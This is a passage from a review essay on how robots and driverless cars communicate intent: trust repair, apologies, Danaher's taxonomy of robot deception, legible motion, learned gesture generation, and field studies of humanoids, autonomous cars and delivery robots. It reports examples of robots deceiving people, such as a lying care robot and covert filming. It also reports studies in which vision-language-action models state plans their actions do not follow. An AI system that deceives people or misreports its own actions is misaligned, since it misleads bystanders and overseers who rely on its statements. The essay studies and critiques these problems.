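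When the user questioned the time, the more transparent robot gave details from its records, including that someone had updated the schedule from an iPad through the family's shared account. Only 22% of its viewers thought the user was at fault, compared with half of those who saw the robot that gave no explanation. The share who suspected that someone else had changed the information was 35% with the transparent robot and under 5% with the other. The explanation did not significantly change what people said they would do, as 63% said they would follow the transparent robot and 73% the other.

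An explanation can therefore help people understand what may have gone wrong without making them much more cautious. The robot that explained nothing left many people thinking that the human had made the mistake.

### Admitting mistakes and apologising

Other researchers have studied what a robot should do after it visibly fails. They usually call this trust repair and treat a rise in trust as success, but whether the rise is good depends on what the robot can do.

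Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with TIAGo, a robot with one arm. Person and robot took turns to fit flat pieces into a printed outline. In three of the puzzles, the robot failed on purpose. It might freeze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or fail to grip a piece and carry on as if it had. It responded in a different way each time:

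- It said nothing and continued.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any necessary fixes.
- It said exactly what had gone wrong, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, corrected the mistake.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot had misplaced or dropped a step in handling a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it admitted the failure than if it said nothing. Whether the robot corrected the mistake or left that to the person made no significant difference. Admitting to a freeze had no significant benefit, perhaps because many people took the pause for ordinary processing time.

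A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes is a better partner than one that doesn't, so people had good reason to trust it more after a correction. It is less clear that they had good reason to when the robot only admitted that something might be wrong. The questionnaire asked how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, and admitting a problem doesn't make it better at gripping. But the admission does tell the person when to step in, and people can work well with an unreliable machine that always reports its failures.

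Every participant encountered one failure that the robot did not report. Someone who heard it admit a mistake in the second puzzle might have concluded that silence meant success, which could have been false by the fourth. The researchers measured trust only with questionnaires, so they can't say whether an admission led people to check the robot's work more or less carefully.

People could also take the robot's mistake for their own. One participant said of the wrongly placed piece, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

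*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 students worked with a robot dog that had an arm, a screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building, and in another it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot succeeded once and showed a happy face, then failed once, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every step.

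In the delivery task, trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure. The apology raised it to 65.6, restoring 44% of the lost trust. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1, then rose to 61.8, a recovery of 38% of the loss.

The robot had done nothing between the failure and the apology to show that it could now perform the task. Ratings of its warmth still rose to the high 70s in the delivery task, above where they had started. Ratings of its competence recovered less, from the low 50s to the low 60s. The students evidently distinguished a pleasant robot from a capable one, but not completely, because their opinion of its competence also rose without new evidence.

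That doesn't necessarily mean they ended up trusting it too much. They had seen one success and one failure, and a single failure may have lowered their trust further than it should have. A score of 65 on a trust scale does not correspond to any particular success rate, so the study can't show whether the apology moved people's trust closer to the robot's real ability. The study also had no group that saw the failure without the apology, so some of the recovery may have come from the initial disappointment wearing off.

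If a robot apologises equally well whether or not its fault is likely to recur, its apology can't help people decide when to rely on it. The admissions in the tangram study were potentially more useful, because people learned from them there was something to fix.

### Three kinds of robot deception

A robot dog that droops when a student finds the wrong cube is not disappointed, and a sad face on a screen does not mean that a machine feels regret. People disagree about whether such displays are deceptive. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal against the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves a further purpose of the robot or of someone behind it. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about.

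External state deception misrepresents something in the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misreports a patient's health to sell her unnecessary treatment. Hidden state deception conceals an ability or internal state that the robot has. The standard example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. Superficial state deception suggests an ability or internal state that the robot lacks, as when it appears to look at someone but can't see. A single movement can involve more than one type of deception. In deceptive motion planning, for example, a robot that heads for a decoy hides its real goal and signals one it doesn't have.

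Danaher regards hidden state deception as the most serious kind and calls it a form of betrayal, but he argues that most superficial state deception isn't deception. We can't observe other people's feelings directly, so we judge them by how they behave, and he thinks we should judge robots the same way. In his view, if a robot consistently behaves as if it cares about someone, and its behaviour is complete enough, that person is entitled to treat the care as genuine. *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception* notes that his claim is about the evidence people may rely on, not about what robots are really like inside.

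A single cue can mislead. Eyes painted on a robot shouldn't convince anyone that it can see. An observer could check, for example, whether its gaze follows them around the room or whether it can describe what they are wearing.

In *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and computer scientists argue that people who overestimate a robot's abilities may trust it too much. They think Danaher underestimates this harm. As they interpret him, a false sign of ability should at worst make people too cautious. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a robot is watching her will behave more carefully than she needs to.

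This objection seems right for robots that move among people. A pedestrian who wrongly thinks a delivery robot has seen her may step in front of it. She has a few seconds to decide and can't test whether it can describe her coat. Danaher's argument also depends on inner states being unobservable, which is plausible for affection but not for detection, since an engineer can check the robot's log to see whether it detected her.

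Berzuk and colleagues doubt that telling people the truth about a robot is enough to protect them. They cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue a tedious task whenever they tried to stop. Nearly half obeyed, even though many believed that the robot was broken or mistaken. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which people respond to a machine socially while knowing what it is. The students with the robot dog had also been told that it might make mistakes. Attentiveness still affected their trust, but every group heard the warning, so the experiment can't rule out that it helped.

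### Which deceptions people accept

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 members of the public about Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. Each person read one short story. In the story about the world, a care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband, who died three years ago, will be home soon. The truth could cause her pain. In the story about a hidden ability, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the story about an inner state, a robot in a shop helps a woman carry a couch and says that it will be sore tomorrow. She worries about it, tells it to stop, and finds another colleague to help.

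| | Lie about the husband | Secret filming | Pretended soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 23 | −75 | −39 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| Called it deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |

People found the robot's lie and its pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretence. Over half of those who read about Maria justified the lie, mostly by saying that it prevented harm or spared her feelings. Only 27% offered one of the common justifications for the pretended soreness, nearly always that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues.

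This counts against the idea that ordinary people see nothing deceptive in a robot's show of feeling. It doesn't refute Danaher, who argues about how people should judge such signals, not how they do. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about the soreness story than about the others, in line with the disagreement among ethicists, but the proportions who were unsure did not differ significantly.

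The survey can't show that people generally object to one kind of deception more than another, because it used only one story for each kind and the stories differed in other ways. The lie protected a vulnerable woman, while the filming invaded a guest's privacy for someone else's benefit. If a robot had lied to Maria to sell her something, far fewer people would presumably have approved. Motive and harm may explain more of the answers than Danaher's categories do.

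In the filming story, 80% also thought that someone besides the robot was being deceptive, usually the property's owner or manager. In the other two stories, at least three-quarters named nobody else, although a programmer or employer had presumably decided that the robot should talk about being sore. People may therefore be less inclined to look for a human motive behind a robot's show of feeling than behind a hidden camera.

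Reading about a deception is also different from being its target. Readers of the couch story know from the start that the robot has no feelings, whereas Anita acts out of concern for it. The students in the trust experiments trusted a robot more when it did a happy dance or made a sad face, and several found these displays charming or comforting. People who disapprove of pretended feelings when they read about them may still respond to them in person.

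### Motion that shows what a robot cannot do

When the smoke experiment came out, Howard, one of the researchers, argued that robots that inspire trust should also be able to reduce it when that trust would harm people. Naderi and colleagues call this trust dampening. Their examples are a robot that is open about its limitations and one that reports how confident it is.

A robot can also do this through motion. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) addresses the problem that a robot which can't do a task often just stops or never starts, so onlookers can't tell what it was trying to do or why it failed. The paper's planner searches for the movement that most closely resembles successful performance of the task within the robot's physical limits. For example, a robot that can't lift a heavy object can hold on to it and visibly try to raise it. Like the curved reach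 in legible motion, the attempt comes from an optimisation, so an animator doesn't have to design a gesture for each task.

In a user study, the robot's attempts helped people understand what it was trying to do and why it couldn't. People also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again.

People can become more willing to work with a robot without their trust becoming better calibrated. If an arm's attempt shows that it is too weak for a full bottle, people should stop giving it full bottles but keep giving it empty ones. A study could test this by recording which jobs people give the arm before and after they see the attempt. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the visible effort has the same effect as the dog's drooping head and simply makes people sympathise with the robot. The medication study gives another reason for caution, because after an explanation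 its viewers better understood the possible causes of an error but did not act very differently.

The method also requires the robot to detect that it can't do the task. This is realistic for limits of weight or reach, which an engineer can measure and put into the planner. Errors of judgement are much harder to detect. If a robot recommends the wrong answer to a puzzle because it has misjudged the pattern, nothing triggers hesitation, and it will walk up to that answer as it would to the right one.

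## Demonstrations of robots whose expressive behaviour is generated by learned models

Most of the signals described so far came from a formula or from a designer who chose each lean and gesture by hand. A formula can wrongly predict what people will infer, and designers cannot script a gesture for every situation in a home. Researchers have therefore tried using learned models to estimate how clear a movement is, produce movements of a chosen clarity, and select gestures and words that suit a social situation.

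### Learning what people will infer

*SLOT-V* replaces the hand-made observer model with a neural network. The network takes a point on the robot's path and a possible goal, and returns a number for how strongly passing through that point suggests that goal. The software adds up these numbers along the path for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. The network is meant to be trained on people's guesses. Researchers would show people movements, ask them to guess the goal, and adjust the network until its probabilities matched the share of people who chose each goal.

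In the published experiment, the researchers simulated 100,000 reaches by a robot arm across 250 arrangements of cubes and labelled them with four existing formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score. They used no human guesses. When the cubes stood in new positions, the network reproduced the formulas' labels with 88% to 100% accuracy. It can evidently represent all four formulas, but it also learns their errors. Even a perfect imitation would therefore match people's guesses only moderately well, as the formulas do.

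The network needed about 10,000 labelled reaches to get to 80% accuracy, which the researchers consider too many for people to label by hand. Estimating what share of people choose each goal also takes several guesses per reach. At 20 guesses per reach, 10,000 reaches would require 200,000 guesses.

### Motion with adjustable legibility

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets the user set how clearly a robot's movement shows its goal, from −1 for ambiguous to 1 for legible. Most legible planners look for the clearest movement they can find. The system uses two diffusion models, which generate outputs by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The first takes the robot's starting point, its goal, the chosen setting and a map of how strongly each position suggests that goal,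 and outputs a rough path. The second turns that path into arm movements.

The training signal again came from a formula. Shi and colleagues generated a varied set of smooth curves, scored each one by how early it came closer to the right goal than to the wrong one, and ranked the curves for each target. They labelled the most legible curve 1 and the most ambiguous −1. They describe 0 as the most predictable setting, but it is only the middle of the ranking, and people may not expect a curve from the middle.

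The system was tested on simulated reaches for one of two blocks, without human participants. At the most legible setting, the arm always reached the correct block. It scored 3.88 for one target and 3.95 for the other on a measure that rewards keeping away from the wrong block early, compared with 3.05 and 3.24 for an ordinary diffusion policy. An earlier diffusion model that can only optimise for maximum legibility did about as well, with 3.85 and 3.95. Raising the legibility setting steadily improved the score, but nobody has checked whether people would notice the difference.

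### Turning an instruction into a gesture

Language models can propose gestures that no engineer planned. *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes GenEM, an early system that does this with GPT-4. GenEM takes an instruction or a social situation, such as someone walking past a robot that cannot speak. GPT-4 first describes what a person would do, perhaps make eye contact and nod. It then adapts this to the robot's body, for instance by replacing a smile with a pattern on a light strip, and writes code to carry it out. Users can ask for changes in ordinary language. The system needs only a few examples in each prompt and no new training.

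In two online studies, 29 and 23 people watched videos of a mobile robot performing ten behaviours. They saw GenEM's versions, versions refined with user feedback, and versions by Dooley, the animator who had worked on the PR2 scenes. In both studies, people rated the refined version worse than Dooley's for two behaviours and better for two others. Mahadevan and colleagues took this as support for their prediction of no significant difference overall. But their equivalence tests did not show that any of the versions were within half a point of each other on the seven-point scales. People rated how competent the robot seemed, how hard it was to understand and how confident they were that they had understood it. These ratings do not measure whether they understood it correctly.

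Before the first study, six people familiar with the robot ranked five of GenEM's attempts at each behaviour, and the researchers used only the top one in the videos. In a separate test without this selection, 44 of 50 attempts ran successfully, and an experimenter judged that eight broke a social norm. With a simulated four-legged robot, 39 of 50 ran successfully. All five of its attempts at approaching a person broke a norm, in some cases because the robot went to the person's exact position instead of stopping at a safe distance.

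### A live demonstration in a classroom

*ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model with a learned policy so that the robot can handle objects as well as gesture. The vision-language model, GPT-5.2, receives camera images, the user's spoken request and the conversation so far. It returns a list of steps, such as approach, wait or hand over, with settings for the style and intensity of the gesture. The policy, π0.5, turns each step into movements of the base and arm. If the user interrupts, GPT-5.2 replaces the remaining steps. The framework adds no training objective that rewards gestures that people read correctly.

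The researchers demonstrated it on a small wheeled robot with one arm, in front of a university mechatronics class. The robot followed a researcher around, held a tool during an assembly job and gave it back on request. It also nodded and acted out confusion and celebration. Afterwards, 23 students, 21 of them men, rated 19 statements from 1 to 5.

The students' median rating was 4 for how easily they could understand the robot's actions and interpret its intentions. It was only 3 for whether they would use such a robot, whether they would feel comfortable working near it and whether it appeared safe, and nobody gave the last two a 5. Their median agreement with "I would not trust the robot to safely hold objects" was also 4, although they had just watched it hold a tool. The students found the robot easy to read but didn't trust it with a physical task. Whether their caution was justified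 depends on how often the robot drops things, which the questionnaire didn't measure.

The paper is inconsistent about predictability. The statement that the robot did not behave predictably also had a median of 4. Pashangpour and colleagues take this to mean that students found the robot predictable, yet they interpret the 4 for the similarly negative statement about holding objects as distrust. They may have reversed the scores for only one of the statements. If they didn't, the students found the robot unpredictable, which would contradict one of the paper's main conclusions.

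The class saw only the expressive robot, so its answers can't show what the gestures added. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025) did make a comparison in *ELEGNT*, although they designed the movements by hand. They built a robotic desk lamp at Apple and filmed it doing six tasks, with and without expressive movement. The 21 viewers whose answers they kept, all recruited within the company, gave the expressive lamp an average of 56 out of 100 and the plain one 29. Part of the gap arose because the plain lamp didn't move at all while playing music or chatting. In the three practical tasks, expressive movement had no significant effect on how intelligent or engaging the lamp seemed, or on people's willingness to interact with it. One viewer found the expressive lamp less "predictable" when it was lighting a photograph.

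In another practical task, the user sent the lamp to a spot it couldn't reach. The expressive version paused as if hesitating, strained forward, looked back at the user and shook its head. One viewer said the effort "seems fake", which was fair because the lamp was playing back a recorded movement. Kwon, Huang and Dragan's planner, by contrast, computes a robot's failed attempt from its physical limits.

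### What connects a gesture to an action

The lamp's hesitation would have looked the same even if the spot had been within reach. Robots with learned models can have the same problem when one component produces the gesture and another produces the action, because the gesture may not show what the robot will do.

Suppose a woman is at a kitchen table with an empty bowl and a cup of hot tea that she is still drinking. She asks a robot to clear up.

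A robot might compute its signals from its plan. For example, the software picks a bowl, turns the robot's head towards the bowl's coordinates, announces "bowl" through the speaker and bends the arm's path away from a cup. If the plan switches to the cup, the signals change too, and the person watching has a moment to move it. The signals can still mislead the person if the robot's vision system misidentifies the cup as a bowl or if the plan changes late in the reach, but an engineer can compare the signals with the plan. Shi and colleagues' system works this way, because its goal is an explicit input and the reach itself is the signal.

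Alternatively, a single model might generate both the signal and the action. Given the camera image and the user's request, it outputs the sentence "I'll take the bowl" and the motor commands. The two matched in its training data, so they will probably match on a familiar table. On an unfamiliar one, the sentence might name the bowl while the hand goes to the cup. ExpressMM has a related weakness. GPT-5.2 plans the gestures, but a separate policy produces the movement, and the framework doesn't check that the movement carries out the plan.

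A robot might also generate its signal from the social context alone, as GenEM does. If the language model is told that the robot is clearing a table where someone is sitting, it might produce a glance, a nod and "Excuse me, let me get that for you." The robot would give this same polite signal whether its arm was heading for a bowl or the person's cup, or had jammed. The person might take the nod to mean that the robot had noticed she was still drinking, and so let go of her cup.

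### Whether robots do what they state

In 2026, several groups studied vision-language-action models, which are learned policies built on models trained on images and text. They measured how well the signals these models generate alongside their actions match the actions. Some of the models write out their reasoning or a plan before generating an action, so researchers can compare the text with the action.

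*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on unusual driving scenes such as road closures and accidents. A classifier extracted the steering and acceleration described in each model's written reasoning and compared them with the planned path. All four actions in a scene had to match, a strict standard that was met in only 3% to 50% of scenes, depending on the model. On average, 50% to 77% of the individual actions matched. The model that planned the best paths had a full match in only 14% of scenes.

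When the text and the path disagreed, the text usually described the better driving. An engineer could use this to improve the driving, but it would make the text more dangerous on a display outside the car, because a pedestrian would read a sensible plan to slow down and have no reason to doubt it while the car kept its speed.

Training can reduce the mismatch. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a driving model to produce accurate paths and another to produce accurate paths that were also consistent with its reasoning. They tested each on about 20,000 scenes from German roads, using Gemini to judge consistency.

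| Training | Path matches stated manoeuvre | Path matches stated justification |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving examples only | 60% | 43% |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 74% | 59% |
| Plus reward for accuracy and consistency | 83% | 71% |

The reward for consistency made the paths about 4% less accurate than the reward for accuracy alone. Even with the consistency reward, the stated manoeuvre and the path disagreed in about one scene in six. Foutter and colleagues also point out that a perfect match wouldn't prove that the action came from the reasoning. A model could write consistent text and compute its action without using that text.

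In *Says Left, Reaches Right*, Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026) studied G0.5, a robot model that writes a plan and then generates arm movements in the same stream of output. In normal operation, an arm made a clear reach in 35 of the test samples, and it was always the arm named in the instruction. The researchers then edited the model's internal activity to swap the representations of "left" and "right". The written plan switched sides in 88% of the cases where it named a side, but none of the 35 reaches switched arms. It seems that the plan and the reach normally agree because both depend on the instruction, not because the reach follows the plan.

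Nobody would edit the model's internals this way in a kitchen, and the researchers examined its movement commands without running them on a robot. But the plan also did not match the model's choice of arm in 9% of 164 runs where they left the internals alone and changed only which hand the instruction named.

The link between a model's written reasoning and its actions varies from model to model. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected models' reasoning as the models wrote it. In a simulated driving test, this cut collisions by 30% on the hardest scenes. Correcting the reasoning of a model for handling objects hardly changed its behaviour. Its statements about whether it was gripping an object were correct 90% of the time, up from 69%, but it completed about as many tasks as before.

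The 69% figure matters in itself for a robot that speaks. If the robot said "I've got it" based on this text, a person might let go of an object the robot wasn't holding. The error rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers selected scenes in which the model's statements had contradicted one another.

All these studies compare words with actions. No equivalent measurement appears to exist for the nods, glances or lights of a robot run by a learned policy, and none of these studies tested whether people who saw the mismatches were misled. Written messages are still a sensible place to start, because people were surer of Spot's text than of its body motion. A false message would therefore probably mislead them more than a false lean.

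### Choosing an action that fits the statement

A robot can look for an action that fits its statement instead of correcting the statement. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its next step, such as picking up the soup, and then generates ten possible movements. Software simulates where each one leads, and a vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot carries out the first movement that matches. In the kitchen, this check should reject a movement that ends with the robot holding the cup after it said it would pick up the bowl.

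In simulation, the method completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. With a different background and camera angle, it completed only 45%, although this was over 17 percentage points better than the next-best method. These tests used the simulator itself to predict the results of each movement. In a real kitchen, the predictions would have to come from a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the room, and they would be less accurate.

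The check can also fail when every candidate movement is bad, or when the vision-language model is wrong about the contact between gripper and object. The check covers only the start and end of a movement, so an arm that swung close to the woman's face and ended up holding the bowl would pass.

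## Observations of robots and driverless cars in daily use

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses that stops, moves away or sits down when it detects a person nearby. In the company's promotional video, the robot sits down when a human comes round a corner. Tangermann (2026), a journalist, wrote in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that it "cowers in apparent fear". Another journalist, Pearl (2026), wrote in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* that the same movement looked like deep respect for humanity, but allowed that it might not be.

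### What Digit 5's crouch means

Agility does not describe this behaviour in emotional terms. According to the press release that Pearl quotes, Digit 5 uses several kinds of sensor to detect people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". The robot probably sits so that it has less far to fall if its power is cut. A two-legged robot needs working motors to stay upright, so cutting the power while it is standing could make it fall on someone.

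While the robot is crouching, it hardly matters if people mistake the crouch for fear. A worker who thinks the robot is frightened and a colleague who knows about the safety system both expect it to stay put. Their expectations differ once it stands up. The worker may assume that it will always shrink from her, so she may walk close behind it without any sign that it has detected her. Her colleague knows that a robot that doesn't react may not have detected anyone.

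They may also disagree about when the robot will get up. A frightened animal stays down while the threat is near, but a safety system responds to sensor readings, so the robot might get up if a shelf hid the worker from it. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 gives visual and sound cues when it is about to move. These cues would help the worker if she knew what they meant.

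Digit's crouch could become harder to interpret as companies connect robots to outside equipment. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that is meant to give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. A robot might then crouch because of someone round the corner, and a worker standing in front of it could wrongly conclude that it had detected her.

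All these dangers are hypothetical so far. Two journalists' reactions to a promotional video are weak evidence, and Koetsier says Digit 5 will ship in 2027. Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but that experience is little evidence of how people interpret a humanoid at close range, because Claims Journal notes that the earlier models had to work behind physical barriers. If Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, was right to say in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that every humanoid then had to operate inside a kind of safety cage, other makers' robots can't provide that evidence either.

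Designers are already choosing signals for these robots without such evidence. In Boston Dynamics' webinar *Trends in Robotics*, a speaker weighs whether the humanoid Atlas should use established patterns of light and sound or the preparatory movements that animators use to show what a character will do next. The reactions to Digit 5 suggest a risk in using such movements, because people may read emotions into a humanoid's posture that its designers never intended.

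### Cars with a hidden driver

Researchers know much more about driverless cars, partly because they began studying them before the cars were ready. California required every self-driving car on a public street to have a person in the driver's seat, so for *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid the driver in a costume shaped like a car seat. The driver looked out through thin black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car was an ordinary electric Volkswagen with sensors added as props and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

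At a crosswalk on the Stanford campus, a coordinator radioed the driver so that the car would arrive just as someone was about to cross. On the first day, the car drove cautiously. On the second day, it approached faster, stopped later and briefly started forward after stopping, to imitate a car that detects pedestrians unreliably.

Rothenbücher and colleagues filmed 67 people, and only two clearly walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. They concluded that most people cross normally in front of a driverless car, and that designers may not need to replace the driver's gaze with a robotic face or special lights.

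That conclusion is slightly too strong. Eighteen of the 67 people were at a traffic circle, where the researchers were mainly watching cyclists, so the two who walked around the car, both on the second day, are better compared with the 49 at the crosswalk. The study also did not test the same car with a visible driver, so "normally" is based on the researchers' judgement of the paths people took.

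When the car started forward again, people slowed down or stopped, and some looked repeatedly for a driver. One person described waiting to see what the car would do, starting to cross, and stopping when it seemed about to set off. People could evidently judge what the car would do from its motion as long as that motion was consistent. When it stopped and then moved, they could no longer tell clearly, and some looked for the driver who would normally have shown them.

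They were also forgiving. One person the car had crept towards said a human driver would have got a much worse reaction. Another reasoned that without a driver there could be no human error. These remarks suggest that people may judge a driverless car's mistakes more leniently than a human driver's, much as students excused the attentive robot dog's errors.

*Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) contrasts the Stanford result with another hidden-driver experiment, in which the visible steering wheel was a dummy. Many participants in that experiment said they would not cross in front of a driverless car, because nothing confirmed that they had been seen. Most were willing to cross when the driver made eye contact. The results may differ because people at Stanford were actually crossing on their way somewhere, while the other participants were reporting what they would do.

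The same paper points out that nobody knows when the people at Stanford noticed the empty seat. Someone who noticed it halfway across had decided to cross thinking the car was an ordinary one. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), cyclists passed a car eight times, half of them with the driver in a seat costume, and in the second session they called out as soon as they could tell whether anyone was driving. This records when they could tell, but it also makes people look for a driver when they might not have otherwise.

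Some people treat an apparently empty car as if someone were there to respond. In *I, AV*, an early study by Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023), pedestrians gestured at a car with no visible driver, apparently to thank it or to show that they meant to cross. Thanking the car is harmless, but a pedestrian who signals that she is about to cross may step out believing that the car has understood, when its software may not recognise the gesture.

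### Displays on the outside of cars

Many engineers have proposed replacing the driver's nods and glances with a display on the car. In the largest street test described here, *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) filmed 520 pedestrians on a university campus in Nottingham around a car with a hidden driver. The car carried one of three displays or none. All three had a strip of light with a moving "eye" that blinked on the side where someone was waiting. One had only the strip, another added a smiling face and the words "I'm giving way", and the third added a symbol of a car and the words "Giving way".

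The displays made little difference to how people crossed. More than 80% kept a steady pace whichever display the car showed, and also when it showed none. Almost everyone crossed in front of the car. Of the four people filmed crossing behind it, three did so when it showed the smiling face and one when it showed no display. There was little for a display to improve, because the car drove gently and gave way to everyone.

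Many people had not seen the display in time to use it. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 said they had not realised the car had a display until after they decided to go, and only ten said it had influenced them. Asked for the most important information in their decision, respondents named the car's speed 25 times, its distance 18 times and the display ten times. In a review of earlier research, *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) similarly describes pedestrians as first judging a vehicle by its motion and then looking for an explicit signal to confirm that judgement.

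However, when the researchers asked what future driverless cars should communicate, most answers were explicit signals such as gestures, lights and sounds. People may want a display for reassurance even if they can cross without one. They may also have been imagining harder situations than a campus crossing with a car that yields.

Large and colleagues see their results as support for human-like displays, and the face did attract more and longer looks. But it was no clearer than the car symbol (15 of 23 respondents found the face clear, compared with 14 of 23 for the symbol), and fewer people trusted it (12 compared with 16). Most people found the strip of light alone unclear (15 of 18). It was the only display without words, so the words may have mattered more than the face. That would fit the video experiment with Spot, in which text was easier to interpret than lights.

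A car's display can mislead people even when it is accurate. "Giving way" describes what one car will do, but someone waiting to cross may take it to mean the road is safe and miss a cyclist overtaking the car. According to Large and colleagues, most researchers therefore think displays should describe the car's own intention and not tell people to cross. SPEEDA Edge reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, similarly wants its symbols to inform pedestrians that a car is yielding without seeming authoritative. Careful wording may not prevent this misreading, though, because a person in a hurry has little reason to distinguish "I am stopping" from "you can go".

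People may also see a display meant for someone else. In Nottingham, the blinking light meant that the car had detected someone waiting on that side. If two people are waiting there and the software has detected only one, both will see the same light. Large and colleagues reply that people seldom make this criticism of human drivers, who can't make eye contact with everyone either. But a driver who has looked at a group has probably seen everyone in it, while a detection system can miss one person standing next to another.

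Besides the symbol for pedestrians, Waymo's cars can show drivers behind them that someone is crossing, and display a passenger's initials so that she can find her taxi. Electrek (2023) describes further icons on the roof that warn passers-by when a passenger is about to open a door. A pedestrian near the back of the car could see the sign meant for drivers and assume that the car had detected her, when it was yielding to someone on the far side.

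None of the experiments described here tested what happens when the display is wrong. In Nottingham, a researcher in the back seat watched for pedestrians and changed the display by hand, and the car always did what the display indicated. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites another experiment in which a display and slow driving made people more willing to cross, which is an improvement only if the car is going to stop. The paper notes that nobody in that experiment crossed in front of the vehicle.

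Participants may also learn what a display means before they see it, which bystanders can't count on. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) examines how such instruction affects people's trust, sense of risk and decisions. The experimenters used a closed car park and a car that averaged about 4 kilometres an hour, roughly walking pace, which leaves everyone plenty of time to recover from a misunderstanding.

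### Making way for delivery robots

Delivery robots move slowly enough to share the pavement, and people adjust to them constantly. Pearl, who lives in a neighbourhood with many of them, complains about having to move even an inch to let one pass. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in places where people walk, reports as a recurring finding that people coordinate with passing robots, clear space for them and change their own movements to fit. The study also cites an experiment with a large sweeping robot and a smaller cleaning robot, in which a robot's size and movement affected how people walked around it.

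A pedestrian who steps aside for a robot may have seen which way it was going, or may have given up trying to work that out and left it the whole pavement, so stepping aside doesn't show that the person understood the robot. The robot gets past in both cases, and an operator who measures success by completed deliveries and a lack of collisions will therefore count confused pedestrians' efforts to avoid the robot as good navigation.

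For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers spent two weeks walking with delivery robots in two areas of Seoul. They watched the robots encounter people, animals, sewer covers and uneven paving. If a robot stops or swerves because of a sewer cover that a pedestrian hasn't noticed, she may think it is giving way to her. A phrase like the one in the title wouldn't correct this mistake, because it is only a request to make room and doesn't indicate which way the robot will go.

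A stuck robot needs bystanders to realise that it has not stopped on purpose. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a street study of a robot with a flag and a peephole that gave a view of a screen inside. When the robot stopped, its flag turned as if looking for help, and waved and nodded at passers-by. Bystanders intervened and got it moving again, so at least some people will help a machine that seems unsure of its way.

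The researchers staged the robot's difficulty. One drove it by remote control to the place where it would appear to get stuck, and restored its movement once someone had helped. Another listened to bystanders over a video call and chose replies for the screen, such as an apology for not understanding. The study is useful for learning how people respond to a request for help, but it doesn't test whether a delivery robot could detect by itself that it needed help.

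People also test machines deliberately. Large and colleagues cite street studies in which pedestrians played with an apparently driverless car to see what its sensors could detect, and others in which people behaved aggressively towards it. In their own survey, one of the six people who had not trusted the car to stop was curious to see whether it would. People may draw the wrong conclusion from such tests, because a car that stops for an adult stepping out in daylight may not stop for a child in the rain.

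Most of these accounts describe how bystanders yield to robots, help them and test them, but do not report how often bystanders misjudged what the robot would do.

### Familiarity, collisions and near misses

One great advantage of watching people in ordinary traffic, rather than in an experiment, is that the same people meet the same machines for months. At Stanford, some passers-by photographed the car, and Rothenbücher and colleagues acknowledged that novelty may have affected their observations. People who pass driverless taxis every day will stop photographing them and may also stop checking them.

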